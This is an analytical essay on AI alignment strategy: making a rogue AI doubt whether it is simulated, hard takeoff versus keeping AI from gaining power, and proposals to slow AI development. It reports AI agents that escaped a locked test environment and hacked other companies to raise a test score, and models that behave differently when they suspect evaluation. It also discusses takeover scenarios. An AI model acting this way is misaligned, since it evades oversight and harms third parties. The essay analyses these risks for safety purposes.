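A calculation is different, because its answer is just as correct inside a simulation. Nelson's example was therefore well chosen, and in 2010 defenders of his plan accepted that it would work only on AIs with limited goals of this kind. Bostrom later called the general idea "anthropic capture". *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) explains that Bostrom applied it to an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals that thinks it may well be simulated.

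An AI might also give simulated results less weight than real ones. One reader in 2010 gave an example in which an agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being simulated. If it cooperates, it loses 10 if it is real and gains 10 if it is simulated. If it refuses, it gains 50 if it is real and loses 100 if it is simulated. With equal weights, cooperating is worth 0 and refusing is worth −25, so it should cooperate. If simulated results count only a thousandth as much as real ones, cooperating is worth about −5 and refusing about 25, so it should refuse. The agent cooperates only if it gives simulated results at least about 55% of the weight of real ones.

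Matolcsi's offer of real planets largely solves this, because a paperclip maximizer can turn them into real paperclips. It doesn't work for an AI whose goal concerns the particular people in its world, since the AI may lose interest when it learns they were simulated. The simulators also can't ethically give ten planets to an AI that wants to do something horrible with them. Matolcsi would try to negotiate a substitute, but accepts that sometimes there may be none.

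### Guessing which AIs to simulate

Nobody knows what a rogue AI would want. A mathematician in the 2010 discussion gave as examples the digits of pi, large prime numbers and several constants from their own research, and added that other researchers would have their own lists. With so many possibilities, any one AI might think it very unlikely that somebody had simulated it. Someone replied that the friendly AI could simulate a random sample of the AIs that people might have built, which would leave each of them somewhat unsure whether it was in a simulation.

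Soares made a stronger version of the objection. Suppose only a thousand kinds of AI really arise, but the simulators can't distinguish them from a trillion kinds that don't. Then only one simulation in a billion would be of a kind that arises. Soares concluded that a real AI should be nearly certain it was not simulated.

Matolcsi answered that the AI can't tell whether it is one of the thousand either. His example has only two AIs, a real one that wants paperclips and a simulated one that wants corkscrews. Each knows that one of them is simulated, but not which. Both should give up a planet in the hope of receiving ten, even though the simulators never guessed that the real AI wanted paperclips. The argument is convincing if a young AI is no better than a mature civilization at judging which kinds of AI really arise, and it is hard to see how it could be better.

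After Matolcsi proposed a bet on the question, Soares conceded the point. The simulators could even watch for real alien species about to launch a rogue AI and use those as their sample. But Soares still thinks the arrangement amounts to aliens buying humanity from the AI that conquered it. Some aliens might treat people kindly out of reciprocity, but others would have their own purposes, so he expects the result to be weird rather than nice.

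### Whether the AI would see through it

In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against a cruder plan they have heard from AI researchers. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it could never be sure it had reached the real world.

They argue that a smart AI would easily tell a simulation from the real world. The real world is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from, its laws of physics are simple enough to stand alone, and it responds in ways that are hard to fake. If a superintelligent AI makes a clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades by human-level minds may follow within a day. Developers could generate a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that reflected human-level thought.

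This argument is strong against anything today's companies could build, and Matolcsi agrees that people can't fool a superintelligence with current technology. It is much weaker against simulators more capable than the AI. They could produce the billion trades, and their world might have different physics and far more computing power. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* even proposes that simulators remove evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic themselves, though it is far from clear that anyone could do this.

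Some evidence suggests that an AI may act differently when it believes it is being watched. Habdank describes stress tests in which Claude had to judge whether a situation was real before it acted. It misbehaved less when it said it was being tested. In other experiments, models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. Habdank also notes that OpenAI's agents knowingly broke rules during evaluations in 2026, so this awareness doesn't always prevent misconduct. These models were also reacting to the possibility of an ordinary test by their developers, which is very different from giving up a planet because a distant civilization might be watching.

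### What the AI thinks the simulators want

An AI that thinks it is simulated still has to guess why. Yudkowsky and Soares see no particular reason for imagined simulators to favor AIs that treat people well, since a simulator might just as easily be upset if the AI didn't kill everybody.

By Nelson's arithmetic, p has to be greater than about q + 0.001, where q is the probability of a judge who switches off AIs that spare people. A 10% chance of a friendly judge is therefore useless if there is also a 10% chance of a hostile one. Matolcsi argues that the two are not equally likely, because the descendants of a civilization like ours have an obvious reason to simulate this moment in history. He also means his essay to be evidence for future AIs that some people want to do it. This seems a fair reason to think p is larger than q, but it doesn't show by how much.

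One of Matolcsi's readers suggested that a rogue AI that had won could also simulate many young AIs and reward those that ignored people, to reassure its earlier self. Matolcsi replies that the simulations take few resources to run, but the rewards take many. Some people would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, and an AI that valued all planets equally would have no reason to offer more than they would.

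Believing in simulators doesn't by itself make anyone kinder. Habdank cites Hanson's argument that people who might be living in a simulation should care less about others and try harder to be entertaining. Habdank proposes giving AIs a complete worldview in which the universe exists to train human minds, and the universe and the AI would both end if humanity did. The paper suggests experiments to test whether this would improve an AI's behavior.

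An AI that tries to please imagined simulators can also be influenced by bad ones, who could change its decisions in the real world without contacting anyone there. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi describes an honest AI adviser that people consult about whether to fight an alien civilization or accept its demands. The adviser decides that it is probably in a simulation, and that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. It predicts that they will make surrender look like a success, so it recommends surrender.

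Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises a similar possibility for AIs that try to do well by whatever standard is used to select them. Such an AI might help with a takeover because it expects future AIs to reward it, or because it believes one of them is already simulating it.

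## Accepting a hard takeoff or preventing the AI from gaining power

If people could still switch an AI off, they would not need to make it wonder whether its world was real. It would be safer to stop the AI from becoming too powerful to switch off. But people who count on a hard takeoff to make simulations accurate can't easily recommend this, because the insight, computing power and data that would improve the simulations would also make the AI powerful.

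### The dilemma

Written out as an argument, the difficulty has three premises:

1. If a hard takeoff happens, the simulation gap closes, but people may lose control of the AI at about the same time.
2. If people keep the AI from gaining power, they stay in control, but the gap stays open, so plans that need accurate simulation can't start.
3. Either a hard takeoff happens or people keep the AI from gaining power.

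It follows that such plans either never start, or start when people may no longer be able to correct them.

This argument is a reconstruction. People who write about the speed of takeoff or how to slow it mostly discuss control without mentioning simulation.

The dilemma is more serious for some people who rely on the claim than for others. It is not a problem for someone who warns that an AI might design self-replicating machines, since the warning is about losing control. Nelson's plan to make a rogue AI doubt its surroundings needs accurate simulation only in a future where people already have a friendly AI. The dilemma is much more serious for indirect normativity, because the simulation has to determine what the AI does with its power. If the AI gains power before it can run the simulation accurately, it has to act, or decide not to, while it still has only a poor idea of its goal.

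### The case for accepting a hard takeoff

In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Gopal Sarma (2017) points out that the phrase "intelligence explosion" makes people think of a nuclear chain reaction, and so of upheaval, although it describes only the AI's intelligence. A far more intelligent AI would also act with more information, insight and skill. Sarma argues that if its designers had given it human values and a stable goal, a hard takeoff would be *less* disruptive than a soft one.

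This is plausible, though incomplete. In a soft takeoff, people might spend years with AI systems that could put many of them out of work and break into their computers, but weren't yet wise enough to manage the consequences. A well-designed AI that got through this stage in a week would probably do less damage.

However, Sarma gives no reason to expect the design to be right, and acknowledges that a soft takeoff may let people step in if the first systems have flaws. In a hard takeoff, the design has to be right the first time.

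A rough calculation shows how confident the designers would need to be. Suppose a hard takeoff is worth 100 if the design is right and 0 if it is wrong. A soft takeoff is worth only 95 even with a good design, because it is more disruptive, but people have a 50% chance of noticing a bad design and fixing it, which also gives 95. If p is the chance that the design is right, the hard takeoff is better when

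100p > 95p + 0.5 × 95 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 90%. Even if people had only a 10% chance of fixing a bad design, p would have to be above about 66%.

The design also has to stay correct while the AI redesigns itself. If each of ten redesigns has a 2% chance of damaging the goal, the goal survives all ten about 82% of the time. If somebody checks every version and repairs nine out of ten faults, it survives about 98% of the time. People can't do this checking when a redesign takes hours. Another AI might be able to, but then somebody has to know that the second AI is trustworthy.

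Sarma also points out that an AI's ability to find goals acceptable to everyone depends partly on its resources, which counts against prevention. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but may well have a conflict if there is only one. An AI that people keep short of resources may therefore face conflicts that an AI with more resources could avoid. But people could hold the extra resources themselves, at least until they knew what the AI would do with them.

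An AI might also choose not to seize power. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models an economy in which the strong can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that wants only paperclips starts with no strength. Gans, an economist, assumes it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, so the fastest way to gain power is to switch on one that specializes in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and keep everything for itself. The paperclip AI would have the same problem with the specialist that people have with the paperclip AI, so it would leave the specialist switched off.

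If this AI could still switch on research specialists, it might produce accurate simulations without taking over. But this depends heavily on the assumption about specialists. An AI that could rewrite its own code, or give the specialist the same goal it had, would have no conflict with the AI that resulted. An AI that distrusted all its successors might also refuse to build better researchers, which would stop the takeoff and leave the simulation gap open.

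### Proposals to slow AI down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that slowing down would require, but as Mowshowitz notes, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

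A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training its models.

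Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave that incident as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators nearly the access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

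In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in November, including a speed limit on self-improvement. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

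A takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives a rough idea of what such waits would achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses it to estimate delays to two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses it to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
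|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 day wait) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 day wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The mathematician Häggström (2026) gets a larger number in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* by assuming that nothing happens during the waits. If six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He considers even that absurdly little. The six-week training delay probably achieved less. Lifland estimates that it postponed dangerous abilities by two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

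A required wait between generations would interfere most with a fast takeoff, which is the kind people fear most. Suppose an AI would otherwise go through ten generations in two months. With a 60-day wait, the first generation would have to do all the research in those two months, without later generations to speed it up. But the rule works only if people can enforce it, and an AI that has copied itself to computers outside the company could ignore it.

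*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes instead to limit how companies use their chips. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. They would then move computing away from research on new capabilities and toward serving customers and safety work. In one example, such research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something more lasting.

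Cutting research's share of the chips from 64% to 15% would leave it with less than a quarter of the chips it had before. Under the growth equation for software, the next doubling of efficiency would then take about four times as long if research effort carried over fully into progress (λ = 1), and about twice as long if λ were 0.5. But the cut wouldn't change the returns parameter r, so if r is above 1, the same explosion would still happen, only later and over a longer period.

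### Deterrence between states

Countries could also try to prevent a takeoff by threatening one another. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compared it to nuclear deterrence. If one country seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. Knowing this, each country would have less reason to try.

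The threat doesn't rely on anyone's goodwill, but it does rely on rivals noticing in time, which is much harder for a software intelligence explosion than for the construction of a missile base. Satellites can photograph a data center, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI. In a hard takeoff, a government might have a few days to detect the change, decide that it was real and act. A government that expected to have so little time might attack early on weak evidence and start a war over a harmless project.

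Better information would help with both problems. Audited records of what chips are doing, like those Larsen and Dean propose for companies, would give governments evidence rather than just suspicion. Amodei also welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. But the more governments can verify, the less they need the threat, because they could agree to limits and check compliance.

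### Rivals who carry on

The most common objection to slowing down is that others won't slow down. In a "prisoner's dilemma", the term Axios uses, two parties would both do better if both cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Two companies might both prefer a careful pace but still race because each is afraid of falling behind.

Anthropic adopted 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended, a difference The Straits Times attributes to pressure from competition and investors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that even six weeks is substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. But if the company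 that took the lead next would be just as reckless, stopping alone might gain very little time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of pauses, finds that a leader who pauses alone has at most about 12 months before a follower overtakes it, whether a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months or 36. This result mostly repeats the study's assumption that the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The study is still useful because it shows that a slower takeoff doesn't by itself give the leader longer to pause.

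Amodei would respond to competition from China partly by holding it back with export controls on chips. He opposes a complete pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, because he wants the benefits of AI and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, much longer than the US lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed.

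The second option, preventing the AI from gaining power, therefore has to apply to every AI. If one country holds back and another doesn't, people in the cautious country give up the simulations and may still lose control to an AI they had no part in designing.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A pause might also make the later takeoff faster. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on making AI more capable. Chip makers keep improving chips during the ban, so when it ends, companies can suddenly train AI with far more computing power than before. Progress may then be extremely rapid until AI catches up with its old trend. People who worry about this call the unused potential an overhang.

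The growth equation can be used to estimate the effect of a pause. If the stock of chips doubles every year, and a five-year pause begins when an AI able to do all the research is ready, the company will end the pause with 32 times as many chips and be able to run 32 times as many AI researchers. If the first doubling of software efficiency would have taken six months without the pause, it would then take less than six days with λ = 1, or about a month with λ = 0.5. A pause could therefore turn a soft takeoff into a hard one.

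This calculation assumes that chip production continues at full speed. Companies might buy far fewer chips if they weren't allowed to train better models with them, although demand from ordinary customers could make up much of the difference. An agreement could also limit the chips themselves. Larsen and Dean's proposal would keep chips in use but wouldn't prevent the overhang, because a company could switch the chips serving its customers back to research as soon as the cap ended.

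*Are there examples of overhang* looks for similar rebounds in the history of other technologies and finds none. This is mildly reassuring, but few technologies have been through anything like a pause on one input while another kept growing. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* makes a better reply, which is that a pause is harmful overall only if the rebound is so fast that people know less about safety when AI reaches a given level than they would have known without the pause. That is possible, especially if most safety research needs models close to superhuman. But a pause directly gives people more time, and those who expect the rebound to outweigh this have to show why.

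*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another mathematical study, finds that a pause in AI development can lower or raise the chance of catastrophe, depending on when it starts. In its model, some of the danger comes from each step up in ability and some from the time that AI spends at each level. A pause adds time at the current level, but when it ends, the company has more chips and gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In one example, an early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, while a pause that starts after about month 12.8 raises it, because the AI that the company keeps running by then is already quite dangerous.

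This model, however, assumes that the danger per month is proportional to speed. Doubling the speed doubles the monthly danger but halves the number of months, so the total danger stays the same. People who worry about overhang think doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly danger, because people miss mistakes when things happen too quickly. If they are right, the gain from an early pause shrinks and may disappear. Both sides can still agree that pausing early is better than pausing late, unless the early models are too weak to learn from, as Amodei thinks those of 2023 were.

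### Who sets the limits

Rules can protect the companies that help write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that governments should regulate it. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. The leading company gains the most from rules that keep every company in its current position. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

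This is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary. The signatories of the July letter worked for several competing companies, most of which were not in the lead. A cap on the *share* of computing that goes to research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would also favor large companies, because 15% of a million chips is far more than 15% of a thousand.

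Limits on AI could also leave power with a few people. A company that kept its AI under firm control and had most of the world's best simulators would have a large advantage in designing drugs, weapons and political campaigns. Outside evaluators and public disclosure are also useful because keeping power from the AI doesn't settle who should have it.

### Options between the two extremes

The third premise, that there will be either a hard takeoff or successful prevention, leaves out a takeoff that lasts years. In a gradual takeoff, people could test each new generation of simulators against experiments and decide what to trust it with. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect human-level AI soon but expect it to transform the world slowly. She suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology.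 Her measure is how many years of progress at the old pace would happen in one calendar year if AI did all the intellectual work of today's scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics.

Measuring takeoff speed in years of progress per year is helpful because the slowest parts of closing the simulation gap are physical, such as measuring materials and scanning brains. If the rate is two or three years of progress per year, people will have plenty of time to check a simulator, even if the AI becomes superhuman at mathematics over a weekend. They may still lose control during that time, because an AI doesn't need physical advances, such as better batteries, to take over a computer network.

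Gradual progress doesn't guarantee enough time, either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that even Christiano, who had expected continuous progress, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Specialized simulators are a clearer exception to the dilemma. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes, Skala predicts molecular energies, and GraphCast predicts the weather. None has goals of its own or any use for power. Each closed part of the simulation gap while people stayed in control, so the second premise is too strong. Prevention needn't stop this work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that even a long worldwide moratorium on advanced AI would allow narrow systems in biology and medicine, and that people could allow more as they came to understand AI better.

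Specialized simulators may not be able to do everything. A simulator that predicts how a protein folds can ignore almost everything else in the world, but a person's considered opinion may depend on anything the person knows. Oh and Gobet's results also suggest that general ability helps in predicting people's choices in unfamiliar situations. A system that could predict what somebody would conclude after years of thought might need to be capable of most of that thinking, in which case it would not really be specialized. An accurate simulator of molecules poses a different problem, because people could use it to design weapons.

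Large computing budgets don't require giving an AI power either. Suppose a company with a million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, uses a tenth of its computing for simulations that people choose and supervise. That is about 3 × 10^27 operations a year, enough to run between a thousand and a million brains at normal speed by Bostrom's estimate of what a brain needs. But if an emulation has to track small sections of every neuron, at 10^22 operations a second, the same amount of computing could run only one brain, at a hundredth of normal speed. It could also produce a vast amount of training data for chemistry. None of this would count as research on new AI capabilities under a cap like Larsen and Dean's, as long as the results didn't go into training more capable general models.

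All of these options let an AI have the insight, computing and data that accurate simulation needs, while trying to withhold reach, meaning some way to act on people, money, machines or networks without permission. An AI would also need reach to escape control. The July incident shows how difficult withholding it may be, since OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a locked environment. Reach is easiest to withhold from a program that only calculates energies from the positions of atoms, and hardest to withhold from a general AI that writes its own code.

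### Which threshold comes first

Arguments about the dilemma usually turn on how fast a takeoff would be, but there are really two dates to consider. Call S the date when people first have simulations accurate enough for a given plan. Call L the date after which they can no longer stop or correct the AI. A plan that takes time t to carry out under human control is possible only if

L − S > t

The dates in this table are invented. Both takeoffs begin on January 1, 2030.

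| Takeoff | First threshold | Second threshold | Time with both simulation and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | February 1, 2030: accurate simulation | April 1, 2030: loss of control | 2 months |
| Soft | 2036: loss of control | 2040: accurate simulation | none |

The hard takeoff gives people two months to use the simulations. In the soft one, people have control for six years but lose it before accurate simulations arrive. Halving the speed of the soft takeoff would be no better for the plan, because people would lose control in 2042 and accurate simulation would arrive in 2050. Speed matters only if the simulations arrive before people lose control. At half the speed, the hard takeoff would give people four months instead of two, which could be decisive if they needed three months to check the results.

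S has to be the date when *people* have the simulations. In Yudkowsky's scenario of self-replicating machines, the AI uses an accurate simulation to take over, so the simulation must exist before people lose control, but it doesn't help them if the AI keeps it secret.

On this view, the best policies delay L more than S. A pause on all advanced computing would delay both and might leave them in the same order. A moratorium that exempts narrow systems would mostly delay L. Amodei's wait has a similar advantage, because it would stop a new model only from improving future models. The model could start work on chemistry as soon as it was ready. Capping research into new capabilities at 15% of a company's chips would leave the rest for other uses, including simulation. People can also bring S forward directly by funding the measurements used to train simulators.

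Whether accurate simulations arrive before an AI can take control may depend on the kind of simulation. Simulators that help to design proteins are already useful, and people are still in control. For simulations of what people would want after long reflection, the AI could probably take control first. An AI doesn't have to simulate anybody's moral development to break into computers, and Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Faithful brain emulation still needs microscopes that nobody has built and years of experiments on animals. A hard takeoff would shorten that work, but it would probably shorten the time needed to take control even more.

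Anyone who wants to take an AI's goals from accurately simulated people therefore has a particularly strong reason to oppose a hard takeoff. They would have to delay L until the emulations were ready, which could take decades, or choose a plan that can start with much cruder predictions and rely on asking living people about the rest.
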